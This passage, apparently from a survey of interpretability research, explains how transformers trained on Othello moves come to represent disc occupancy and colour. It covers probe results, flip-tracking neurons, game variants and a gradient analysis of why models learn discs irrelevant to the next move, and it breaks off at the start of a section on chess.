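An untrained network may already score above 87%, which is halfway between the floor set by the move number and perfect accuracy. A test that dates occupancy by that mark would then place it at step zero and would not measure what training added. A researcher could instead use the untrained network's own occupancy score as the floor, or record when accuracy passes a stricter mark such as 99%. The stricter mark could also show whether the prediction fails for the last few percentage points. Accuracy might rise quickly to 95% and then improve slowly, because the remaining errors involve faint traces of old moves. Splitting the scores by move number would separate these late-game errors from the rest.

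### When captured discs disappear

The shortcut depends on the Othello rule that flanked discs are flipped and stay on the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on several variants of the game. In one variant, DelFlank, players delete flanked discs instead of flipping them, which removes the shortcut. DelFlank also spreads the starting discs across the board and lets a player move next to any disc of their own colour.

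Suppose White has a disc on C3 and Black has one on B3. When Black plays D3, the white disc disappears, leaving C3 empty and available for a later move. The averaging head would still mark C3 as played because its token is in the move list. If a second disc is placed there, the head's reading doubles, although the square holds only one disc. To determine whether C3 is occupied, a model has to check whether any move since the latest placement there has captured the disc, which depends on the colours of the discs along each line at the time.

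Colour, however, becomes easier, because discs in DelFlank never change colour. If a square has been played on and is occupied, its disc belongs to whoever played there last. Most of the difficulty therefore moves from colour to occupancy. If models learn occupancy first in ordinary Othello because of the shortcut, most of that lead should disappear in DelFlank. Comparing checkpoints from both games would test this directly.

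The finished models show that a transformer doesn't need the shortcut. The DelFlank model predicted legal moves about as well as the model trained on ordinary Othello, scoring 0.997 against 0.995 on a scale where 1 means the model's probabilities match the true ones and 0 means uniform guessing. Chawla and colleagues describe the DelFlank board probes as high-fidelity on random DelFlank games, but these three-way probes don't measure occupancy separately.

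The experiments also included a variant called NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost flanked discs flip. As in ordinary Othello, a filled square stays filled. A model trained on both games used nearly identical directions for "empty" in each. The averaging account predicts this, since the same list of moves fills the same squares under either set of rules.

Probes for the DelFlank board scored much lower in one model, which was trained on both DelFlank and ordinary Othello. On move sequences that were legal in both games, probes at layer 5 got about 67% of squares right for the DelFlank board, against about 99% for the ordinary board. This gap is weak evidence of how hard occupancy is to learn, because such sequences are very rare in DelFlank games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both games at move 10, so training rewarded the model very little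 for tracking the DelFlank board on them.

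## Whose disc is on each square: colour and flips in Othello

Colour is harder to track than occupancy because one disc can flip several times within a few moves.

### One disc through three moves

Suppose a game opens D3, C3, C4. Black's disc on D3 traps the white disc on D4 between itself and the black disc on D5, which turns the D4 disc black. White's disc on C3 then traps D4 diagonally between itself and E5 and turns it white again. Black's disc on C4 traps D4 along the row between itself and E4 and turns it black. No other disc flips. The table gives each disc's colour and its label relative to the player about to move.

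| Square | Start (Black to move) | After D3 (White to move) | After C3 (Black to move) | After C4 (White to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | empty | empty | white, yours | white, mine |
| C4 | empty | empty | empty | black, yours |
| D3 | empty | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| D4 | white, yours | black, yours | white, yours | black, yours |
| D4 on the no-flip board | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours | white, mine |
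| D5 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| E4 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| E5 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours | white, mine |

The no-flip board, which ignores flips, differs from the true board only on D4. It shows the wrong colour there after D3 and again after C4. It shows the correct colour after C3 only because the second flip reverses the first.

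Each turn, every disc that doesn't flip switches between "mine" and "yours". D4 is the only disc that flips, so it is the only one that keeps its label. A flipped disc is "yours" both before and after the move, because it first belongs to the opponent of the player making the move and then to the opponent of the player who moves next. *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks* (Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang) describes the relative board as one on which the model always plays the same colour, while the discs already there invert as the game gets longer.

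A disc has the colour of whoever last placed or flipped it, so you can find its colour without counting its flips. If it was last placed or flipped at move *u*, the latest move is *t*, and nobody has passed, then the disc is "yours" when *t* − *u* is even and "mine" when it is odd. For example, *t* is 3 after C4. Black placed the disc on D3 at move 1, so *t* − *u* is 2 and the disc is "yours" to White.

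A pass swaps which colour plays the odd-numbered moves and which plays the even-numbered ones. *From States to Dynamics* points out that the move lists don't mark a forfeited turn, so the same colour moves twice in a row. A network can detect the pass only by working out that one side had no legal move.

### Separating the two players' moves

The attention heads that collect only one player's moves are useful for tracking colour as well as occupancy. Nanda and colleagues show that these heads switch between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves each turn, so one kind always attends to the moves of the player about to move and the other to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues classified every head in their own 8-layer network and found both kinds. In layer 3, the two kinds were equally common and made up practically all the heads. In layer 4, 87% of heads attended to the moves of the player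 about to move. By layer 8, the two kinds together made up only about 27% of heads. Both kinds also appeared in a single-layer network.

These heads swap the labels. When a new move arrives, the heads that were attending to Black's moves switch to White's, so the labels of all the older discs switch between "mine" and "yours" without a separate update.

With one head of each kind, the averaging argument for occupancy also works for ownership. Suppose a probe reads a square's trace from both heads and subtracts the opponent's trace from that of the player about to move. The result is positive if the player about to move placed the disc, negative if the opponent did, and zero if nobody has played there. These signs give the no-flip board, except for the four starting discs, whose labels the network can supply from the move number. So a single round of attention could bring a linear probe to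 about 81%, the no-flip floor.

The same kind of sum could handle flips too, if the residual stream at each earlier move recorded which discs that move placed or flipped. Let *c<sub>j</sub>*(*u*) be 1 if move *u* placed or flipped the disc on square *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let *σ<sub>u</sub>* be +1 if the player about to move made move *u* and −1 if the opponent did, and let *a<sub>k</sub>* be the weight that the heads give to a move made *k* moves ago. The sum is then

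$$r_j(t) = \sum_{u \le t} \sigma_u\, a_{t-u}\, c_j(u)$$

Successive changes to a disc always alternate between the two players, because players can't flip their own discs. The terms for each square therefore alternate in sign. As long as recent moves get more weight than older ones, the latest change outweighs the rest and the sum has the right sign.

The margin can be small, though. Suppose the weight falls by a tenth with each move. A disc placed five moves ago and never flipped gives a reading of +0.59. If one player placed a disc on the previous move and the other has just flipped it, the reading is −1 + 0.9, or −0.1. With equal weights for all moves, the second reading would be zero.

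The known attention patterns are compatible with such a sum. First-layer heads give less weight to distant moves, and Hazineh and colleagues report that heads in later layers attend only to the most recent ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also cites work on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward to later moves. The sum is only a sketch of how the network might track whose disc is on each square. It assumes that the flips made by each earlier move have already been worked out, which is the hardest part.

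### Working out what a move flipped

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the latest move had flipped the disc on each square. Most squares don't flip on any one move, so a probe could be accurate by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of "flipped" predictions that are right with the share of real flips that the probe detects. The score rose from 74.8 out of 100 at the first layer they probed to 97.1 at the sixth.

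The network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that had just flipped, subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where the disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Their edits along the colour directions left an average of only 0.10 errors, so subtracting the "flipped" direction probably doesn't remove all of the network's information about the flip.

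A person would find the flips by updating the board one move at a time. A transformer can do this for only a few moves, because each layer can use only the previous layer's output for earlier moves, so each further update takes another layer. Nanda and colleagues note that a fully recursive calculation would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, whereas Othello-GPT has 8.

But the network doesn't always need the whole chain. In the opening above, occupancy alone determines all three flips. Every move in the training games is legal, so C4 must have flipped something. Its occupied neighbours are C3, D3, D4 and D5. A disc can flip only if there is another disc behind it, and the squares behind C3, D3 and D5 (C2, E2 and E6) are empty. Only D4 has a disc behind it, so D4 must have flipped and is now black. The same reasoning works for the first two moves, but it becomes less useful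 as the board fills up, because more lines have discs all along them.

Some neurons use roughly this kind of condition. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* describes a neuron in the network's second layer that responds when the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong. For instance, if B4 already belonged to the player who moved, nothing flips along that row, but the neuron still pushes C4 towards "yours". Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

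The same study tested how common such rules are by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the latest flips, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5 (the sixth, since numbering starts at 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

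This is limited evidence about colour, because layers 5 and 6 mainly convert the board representation into legal moves. The earlier layers build that representation. Neurons that follow short rules were less common there, and the study suggests that the representation in those layers is spread over many neurons.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found the opposite trend on a 6 by 6 board. Zhang replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the first layer, 58.1% of these features matched a simple rule almost perfectly, compared with 1.8% in the sixth. Individual neurons fit such rules less well, which Zhang attributes to several features sharing each neuron. If so, the larger network's early layers may also contain many rules that examining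 single neurons doesn't reveal. However, these rules don't always involve flips. The first-layer features that Zhang swapped in one experiment detect which move was just played.

Zhang cites earlier work that calls the network's method "a bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of local rules that are each only partly reliable. A network that computes colour this way could learn to handle flips along some lines well before others.

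### Accuracy at each layer

Linear probes with mine, yours and empty labels show the effect of this computation in their accuracy at each layer. The accuracies in the table are from Hazineh and colleagues, and the F1 scores for flips are from Nanda and colleagues, who probed the original Othello-GPT. The third column gives how much of the headroom above the no-flip floor the probe covers. It is approximate because Garg measured the 81% floor on a different sample of games.

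| After layer | Mine, yours or empty | Headroom covered | F1 for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 52% | 74.8 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 73% | 85.8 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 85% | 91.6 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 91% | 94.8 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 95% | 96.4 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 97% | 97.1 |
| 7 | 99.5% | 97% | 96.8 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 97% | 96.3 |

Nanda and colleagues measured three-way accuracies on the original network that differ from these by at most 0.1 percentage points, so two separately trained networks improve with depth in almost the same way. Each layer from the second to the sixth removes between 41% and 47% of the errors left by the previous layer. One would expect this if every layer applies more local rules to a board that is already mostly right.

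These figures show how many layers the network needs to compute colour, but not when in training it learned to do so. Even the first layer's accuracy is almost 10 points above that of the no-flip board, so no layer in the table represents only that board. If the finished network has a stage that does, it is probably between the first attention heads and the first MLP. Nanda and colleagues published the accuracy at that point for occupancy, but not for colour.

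Linear probes that Hazineh and colleagues trained with black, white and empty labels were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. A training curve based on those labels could look flat while the network was learning most of what it encodes about flips.

### Colour as one contrast across the board

Linear probes use separate directions for each square, so they don't show whether "mine" on C3 has anything in common with "mine" on F6. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this on the finished Othello-GPT with a probe that has to share its labels across squares. It gives square *s* and label *c* the score

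$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c$$

where **r**<sub>s</sub> is a learned vector for the square and **f**<sub>c</sub> is a learned vector for the label, the same for all 64 squares. The matrix **B** is a linear function of the activations and is the only part that depends on the position.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with two numbers per label and 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the separate probes to the same size by a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%. The label vectors differ mainly along one axis, which separates empty from occupied squares. A second axis separates the two players' discs. Colour can therefore be read as a single contrast across the whole board, although Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network combines squares and labels in this way. The first axis ranks higher because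 the labels lie farther apart along it, which is not evidence that the network learned occupancy first.

*From States to Dynamics* used a probe of this type to test whether the represented colour changes when a disc flips. It collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, from the early and middle parts of games. It paired each move with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc or change anything on any line through it. The disc should be "yours" after the move that flips it and "mine" after the alternative.

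At layer 5, the difference between the probe's scores for "mine" and "yours" was 14.0 logits higher after the alternative move than after the flip. If the two differences are equally far from zero, the probe is about 99.9% confident after each move, but in opposite answers. Roughly 25 unflipped discs also change labels on every such move, so detecting a flip requires comparing the two moves rather than checking whether a disc changed from "mine" to "yours". Most of the games had also been used to fit the probe, so the result is better evidence of how the network represents a flip than of how accurate the probe would be on new games.

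Li and colleagues found that moderately sized nonlinear probes did worst on squares that had changed very recently or a long time ago. Both results fit the account above. The effect of the latest move depends on the colours that all the earlier moves produced, so the network can work it out only late in its calculation, while the traces of very old moves fade. But the measurement doesn't isolate flips, because it also counts newly placed discs as changes and includes empty squares.

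### Which checkpoints researchers have probed

Researchers could follow colour through training with the public *MetaOthello* models, which Chawla and colleagues released with weights saved after epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250. An epoch is one pass through the training games. Four of the seven models were trained on one game each, and three on a mixture of two. The games include ordinary Othello, NoMidFlip, DelFlank and Iago. Iago has the rules of Othello but a scrambled vocabulary, so each token stands for a different square than in ordinary Othello.

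Chawla and colleagues also released linear probes for mine, yours and empty, but only one set per model, with one probe for each layer and game. They don't state which epoch the probes come from, and they report accuracy by layer, not by epoch. Anyone who wanted a training curve would have to fit new probes to each checkpoint.

Even then, the curve would miss the beginning of training. With 20 million games and 4,096 games per step, one epoch takes about 4,900 steps. By the first checkpoint, the network has already trained on more than a billion moves. The next checkpoints come after about 24,000 and 244,000 steps. Chawla and colleagues say that training converges well before epoch 250, so the last two may be nearly identical. Epochs 1 and 5 are likely to be the most informative. If the network learns most of its colour rules within the first epoch, none of the five checkpoints would show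 that learning in progress.

Other Othello studies have tracked training but have not probed the board during it. Hazineh and colleagues regularly measured the legal-move rate while training networks of several sizes, but fitted probes only to the finished networks. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* plots loss and accuracy during training and uses board probes to compare two ways of training a network. Zhang gives a training curve for the 6 by 6 model and probe accuracies by layer and type of label.

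No published Othello study appears to report board-probe accuracy at a series of training checkpoints, so no one has yet observed whether accuracy reaches the no-flip floor before the network learns about flips.

Flips require extra computation, which is a reason to expect the network to learn them later than it learns who placed each disc. But some flip rules are simple. The neuron for A4 uses only the latest move and two occupied squares, and the network could learn rules like that at the same time.

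A plot of ordinary accuracy couldn't settle this, because any curve that rises from below 81% to near 99.5% must pass through 81%. A better test would fit two probes at every checkpoint, one trained to read the true board and the other to read the no-flip board. If the network first learns who placed each disc, then at some checkpoint the no-flip probe should be almost perfect while the true-board probe is still near 81%. If it learns both together, the true-board probe should pass 81% before the no-flip probe is close to perfect.

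The researcher could also sort discs by how often they have flipped. A network that represents only who placed each disc should do well on discs that have never flipped and on those that have flipped twice, like D4 after C3 in the opening, but badly on discs that have flipped once. If the network tracks flips, it should do well on all three groups.

### NoMidFlip as a control

NoMidFlip would help show which part of a training curve comes from flips. Its rules are the same as Othello's, except that the middle discs of a trapped run don't flip. Suppose Black plays A1, with white discs on B1, C1 and D1 and a black disc on E1. In Othello all three white discs turn black, but in NoMidFlip C1 stays white. The two games treat runs of one or two discs identically.

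This makes colour easier because fewer discs flip, so the no-flip board should be right more often and the floor should be higher. But it also makes colour harder, because whether a trapped disc flips depends on where the run ends, so the rules for longer runs need more conditions.

The finished models' scores suggest that the second effect matters. The NoMidFlip model scored 0.988 and the Othello model 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match with the true move probabilities. The NoMidFlip model fell short of 1 by more than twice as much, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. However, Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, and the score measures how well a model predicts moves, not how well it represents the board.

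Chawla and colleagues examined the extra computation in a model trained on both games, using move lists that are legal in both but lead to different colours on some squares. The MLP in layer 4 wrote a strong signal on those squares and almost nothing elsewhere. Squares that were more likely to differ between the games also had more dissimilar "mine" and "yours" directions, especially from layer 6 onwards. The network therefore seems to use mostly the same board representation for both games and add a separate correction for the squares that differ.

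At the saved checkpoints, occupancy probes should give similar results for the two single-game models. For colour, the useful comparison is on discs in the middle of trapped runs of three or more, because the two rules treat only these discs differently. A network that has learned only who placed each disc would give them the same label in both games, but the labels should differ once it has learned the flipping rule. A difference already present at epoch 1 would show only that the network had learned the rule sometime in its first 4,900 steps.

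## Why the model learns squares that do not affect the next move

Probes recover nearly the whole Othello board, including discs whose colour doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Suppose it is Black's turn and the only discs in row 8 are black discs on B8 and D8 and a disc of either colour on C8. The column and both diagonals through C8 are full. Black can't trap anything along the row from A8 or E8, because the nearest disc is Black's own. Black's legal moves are therefore the same whether C8 is black or white. One turn later the colour matters. If Black's move leaves the row unchanged, White can play A8 or E8 when C8 is white, but can't trap anything along the row when C8 is black.

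Some discs permanently stop affecting play. For example, once the row, column and diagonal through A1 are full, no later move can flip the disc on A1 or use it to trap other discs.

The penalty at each move depends only on how well the model predicts the next one, so dropping the colour of C8 on Black's turn would not increase the penalty on that turn. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn ask which part of the training signal leads the model to learn such colours anyway. They test a disc's relevance by flipping it and recomputing the legal moves. The disc is relevant to the next move if the set of legal moves changes, and irrelevant otherwise. Relevance depends on the board position, so C8 can be irrelevant on one turn and relevant on the next.

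### Storing information for later moves

Attention at later moves reads the residual streams of earlier ones, so a model can lower its loss on later predictions by storing information now. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where what the model computes for its current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

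To show that pre-caching can occur, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task. At each step the model receives a random number *x*, and some of the time it must output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the latest number never helps with the current answer, but if the model computes it immediately, it doesn't have to compute ten sines together later. Using probes, they found that the model did compute it immediately. They then trained models in which the penalty at one step could not change what the model stored at earlier steps. These models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, depending on how often the sum was needed, while normally trained models had errors below 0.1. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26.

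*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) examines how a network stores information that it needs only for later predictions. The researchers trained a transformer on a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit computed from both. The first bit does not help predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. For each sequence, they calculated the ideal belief, which is the probability of each hidden state of the process given that sequence. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between the next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The full set of beliefs could be read only from the activations of all layers combined, not from the final layer alone.

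### Three parts of the gradient

At each training step, the optimiser computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the penalty changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. Rofin and colleagues split this gradient according to the route it takes through the network. Pick a move *i* and a layer *k*, and let *r* be the residual stream vector there. Let *L<sub>j</sub>* be the penalty for the prediction made after move *j*. Let *L<sub>j</sub>*<sup>sg</sup> be the same penalty computed with *r* treated as a constant (sg stands for "stop-gradient"), which removes every route from the penalty to the weights that passes through *r*. The three parts are

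$$g_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$g_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$g_{\text{shared}} = \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The stop-gradient terms cancel when the parts are added, leaving exactly the gradient of the total penalty.

The direct part covers the effect of *r* on the next prediction. On Black's turn in the example, it provides no training signal for storing the colour of C8. The pre-cached part covers the effect of *r*, through attention, on predictions after later moves. Moves before *i* contribute nothing to the sum because *r* can't affect their predictions. White's next turn can provide a signal for storing the colour of C8 through the pre-cached part.

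Everything that bypasses *r* goes into the shared part. This part can still change *r*, because a transformer uses the same weights at every move. If the model learns to compute the colour of C8 in positions where it matters, the same weights will tend to compute it in positions where it doesn't. Of the three parts, only the shared part should help the model learn the colour of a disc that can never matter again, like the one on A1.

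### Measuring each part's influence

Splitting the gradient doesn't yet show what each part does to the representation of a particular square. For that, Rofin and colleagues fit a linear probe to the finished model. Its weight vector *w* gives a direction in the residual stream, and the dot product of *w* with *r* is the reading for that square. They define the *feature mismatch* at an earlier stage of training, with weights *θ*, as half the squared difference between its reading and the reading of the final model, with weights *θ*\*:

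$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

The *influence* of a gradient part *g* is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along it:

$$I(g) = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon g)\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\, g\rangle$$

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a part of the step with positive influence moves the reading closer to its final value. Suppose the final reading for a disc is 1 and the current one is 0.4, so the mismatch is 0.18. The next step raises the reading by 0.015, with 0.010 from the direct part, 0.002 from the pre-cached part and 0.003 from the shared part. The mismatch falls by about 0.6 × 0.015, or 0.009, and the direct part accounts for 0.006 of that.

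Adding up these contributions over all training steps, with a small step size *η*, approximately recovers the mismatch at the start of training:

$$R(\theta_0) \approx \eta \sum_t \left[I(g_{\text{direct}}) + I(g_{\text{pre-cached}}) + I(g_{\text{shared}})\right]$$

The calculation requires training the model twice. The probe directions come from the finished model, so nobody can compute the influences during the first run, and storing every gradient from that run would take an enormous amount of disk space. Rofin and colleagues retrained the model from the same initial weights, with the same random seed and the same order of games, and computed the influences during the second run.

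They also had to adapt the measure to Adam, the optimiser they used, which averages recent gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. They kept a running average for each part and applied the same scaling to all three, so the parts still add up to Adam's step. Their formula for Adam has the opposite sign from the one for plain gradient descent, but they read positive values as progress towards the final model in both cases.

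### Relevant and irrelevant discs in Othello

The Othello model in this experiment has 6 layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, making it smaller than the original Othello-GPT. It trained for 5,000 steps on 5.12 million random games, each used once. Its vocabulary includes a token for a passed turn, so the model doesn't have to infer when a player had to pass.

The probes predicted a value for each square: 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. In the finished model, these predictions correlated better with the true values for relevant squares than for irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

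They suspect that the deepest layers depend more on the direct part of the gradient. The structure of a transformer supports this, because predictions of later moves can use the stream after layer *k* only through attention in the layers above *k*. No attention follows the last layer, so the pre-cached part of the gradient is exactly zero there. Information useful only for later moves can therefore disappear near the output without making predictions worse, as it did in the final layer of Shai and colleagues' model.

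The gap need not be large in every model. Hazineh and colleagues' linear probes still classified 99.5% of squares correctly after the last layer of an 8-layer model. Even if discs that do not affect the next move filled only a tenth of the board and accounted for every error, the probes would classify 95% of them correctly.

To limit the computation, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only on the 16 central squares, leaving out empty ones, and only at every fourth move from the 4th to the 56th. They used the same probe directions for relevant and irrelevant discs but added up the influences separately. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals.

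| Part of the gradient | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helps the model represent relevant discs but has no clear effect on irrelevant ones. Judging by the interval midpoints, the combined influence is about 15.6 for relevant discs and 7.2 for irrelevant ones, and the direct part alone accounts for a difference of that size. The total for irrelevant discs is still clearly positive, and most of it comes from the shared part, which has a midpoint of 6.4, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached part. So the model seems to represent irrelevant discs mainly because it uses the same weights in positions where those discs matter, and secondarily because it will need them later.

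The evidence comes from one random seed, so the intervals don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Rofin and colleagues also found that the influences were noisy and depended on the stage of the game. The direct part generally seemed to become less important relative to the pre-cached part as the game went on, but they say more experiments are needed to confirm this.

The gap in probe scores could also partly reflect a difference in difficulty between relevant and irrelevant discs. Discs surrounded by other discs are more likely to be irrelevant, and they may also have flipped more often, which makes their colours harder to compute. The near-zero direct influence is better evidence for the gradient account, although one would also expect it from the way the experiment defines irrelevance.

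### Training with pre-caching blocked

Rofin and colleagues also trained an Othello model with pre-caching blocked, using the "myopic" training that Wu and colleagues introduced. Attention can still read the streams of earlier moves, but no gradient flows back into them. For example, the penalty at move 20 can change how the model uses what it stored at move 10, but not what it stores at move 10.

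Training became much less stable, and the model never predicted moves as well as the normal one. Its board representation was also much weaker. These probe scores cover the whole board, so they don't show whether accuracy fell most for discs that don't affect the next move.

A simpler task from the same paper suggests why blocking does so much damage. A two-layer model reads a random sequence and must report which token most often came straight after the token A. The natural solution is for the first layer to mark every position that follows an A and for the second to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random sequence, so myopic training doesn't reward the model for making them. The myopic model's accuracy on the first answer was 76%, compared with at least 99% for models trained normally. In Othello, tracking colour probably relies on similar records of which discs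 each move flipped.

This experiment and the table count different things as pre-caching, so this result doesn't conflict with the small pre-cached part in the table. The table classifies routes by whether they pass through the stream at move *i*. For a probe at move 20, a gradient that runs from the penalty at move 20 through the stream at move 20 and then back to move 10 counts as direct, yet myopic training blocks it. The table therefore doesn't show that a model could learn the board without pre-caching.

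The shared part is the largest source of influence on irrelevant discs, but no Othello experiment has tested its effect by removing it. Rofin and colleagues prevented sharing on simple tasks by using separate weights for the first and second halves of the sequence, but they didn't try this on Othello.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain earlier evidence that Othello models' representation of the board is fragile, especially where different boards have the same legal moves. The legal-move rate doesn't reveal this weakness. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping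 any record of the board.

They therefore tested longer continuations on the two models that Li and colleagues had released. One test takes two move orders that lead to the same board and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Another takes two different boards and measures how many of the continuations that are legal on only one of them the model identifies. A perfect score on either test is 1. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on the first test and 1.00 on the second, while the model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27.

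Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the models' moves with random legal ones. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced, the random-game model made only legal moves in 97% of games, compared with 5% for the championship model.

These results show a fragile board only in the championship model, and the tests may be too harsh on that model. The tests treat a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. Good human players avoid many legal moves, so an accurate model of their play should give some legal moves a probability below 1%. A single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations also reduces the same-board score for that pair to zero.

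Evidence that models group boards by their legal moves comes from the later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games, after which its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They then randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, repeated this to make 100 different labellings, and trained a separate copy of the model on 100 examples from each. If the model organises games by board, each copy should usually give the same answer for two move orders that reach the same board, and the answers for two different boards should be unrelated across copies.

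The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves, on a scale from 0 (the copies don't distinguish different boards at all) to 1 (they treat them as fully distinct). Four other types of network showed the same pattern. However, all the test sequences came from the first ten moves of the game, when few lines are full, and all were reorderings of moves that lead to a single board.

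In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba models, which process sequences without attention, first to predict moves and then to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The gradient account fits this pattern. If two boards differ in a single disc and have the same legal moves, that disc is irrelevant by Rofin and colleagues' test. The direct part of the gradient then puts no pressure on the model to distinguish the boards, but the other parts still put some. The account fits less closely when boards differ in several discs. Flipping either of two discs alone might change the legal moves while flipping both does not. Each disc is then relevant, even though the board with both discs flipped has the same legal moves as the original.

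Rofin and colleagues go further and say that the tendency to group boards by legal moves comes from the direct part. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because they measured probe readings in a smaller model and did not run the random-label experiment on that model.

The 2025 study also contains evidence that the transformer stores the colours of discs that don't affect the next move, in a form it can use. Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which player had more discs on the board, which depends on every disc's colour. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. The gain would probably have been much smaller if the model had stored only the discs that affect the next move. However, the extra training may have strengthened colours that were only faintly represented, so this result doesn't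 show how readable they were beforehand.

### Relevance and the order of learning

This account implies that probes should read the colours of relevant discs accurately earlier in training than those of irrelevant discs, because relevant discs receive all three kinds of signal. This difference should depend more on the position than on the square. For example, a checkpoint might represent C8 well in positions where its colour decides whether a move is legal, and poorly in positions where it doesn't. But if the model learns irrelevant discs mostly through shared weights, as the table suggests, the delay could be short, because what the model learns about C8 in one kind of position carries over to the other.

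Summed influence can't show that the model learns relevant discs first, because the sum over all 5,000 steps would be the same whether the model learned a disc's colour in the first 500 steps or the last 500. The mismatch also compares each reading with the final model's reading rather than the true board, so if the final model gets a disc wrong, a step towards that wrong reading counts as progress. Because the sum approximates the mismatch at the start of training, a larger total means that the reading had further to move, not that the probe is more accurate.

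Plotting the influence at each step would at least show when each part was active. Rofin and colleagues did this for a small language model trained on children's stories, but published no such plot for Othello. In the language model, the pre-cached part began to affect how the model represented a word's position in the story partway through training.

A direct test would measure probe accuracy separately for relevant and irrelevant discs at each checkpoint. Each group needs its own no-flip floor, the accuracy obtained by assuming that no disc has changed colour, because one group may contain more discs that have flipped. If the account is right, the share of the possible improvement over this floor that the probes achieve should rise first for relevant discs. The difference between the two groups should then narrow as the probes approach the near-perfect scores of the fully trained models.

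## Where the chess pieces are and what they are

Once an Othello square is occupied, it stays occupied, whereas a chess square empties when its piece moves away and can change occupants in a capture. A chess model has to track whether each square is occupied and, if so, which player owns the piece and which of six types it is. Chess probes usually combine these into 13 labels: six piece types for each player, plus empty.

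### One opening in two notations

The table follows seven moves of a common opening in PGN, which usually omits the departure square, and in UCI, which omits the piece.

| Player | PGN | UCI | Change on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | e4 | e2e4 | White pawn goes from e2 to e4 |
| Black | e5 | e7e5 | Black pawn goes from e7 to e5 |
| White | Nf3 | g1f3 | White knight goes from g1 to f3 |
| Black | Nc6 | b8c6 | Black knight goes from b8 to c6 |
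| White | d4 | d2d4 | White pawn goes from d2 to d4 |
| Black | exd4 | e5d4 | Black pawn leaves e5 and replaces the white pawn on d4 |
| White | Nxd4 | f3d4 | White knight leaves f3 and replaces the black pawn on d4 |

Over the last three moves, d4 holds a white pawn, then a black pawn, then a white knight. The square stays occupied, but the colour of the piece on it changes twice and the type changes once.

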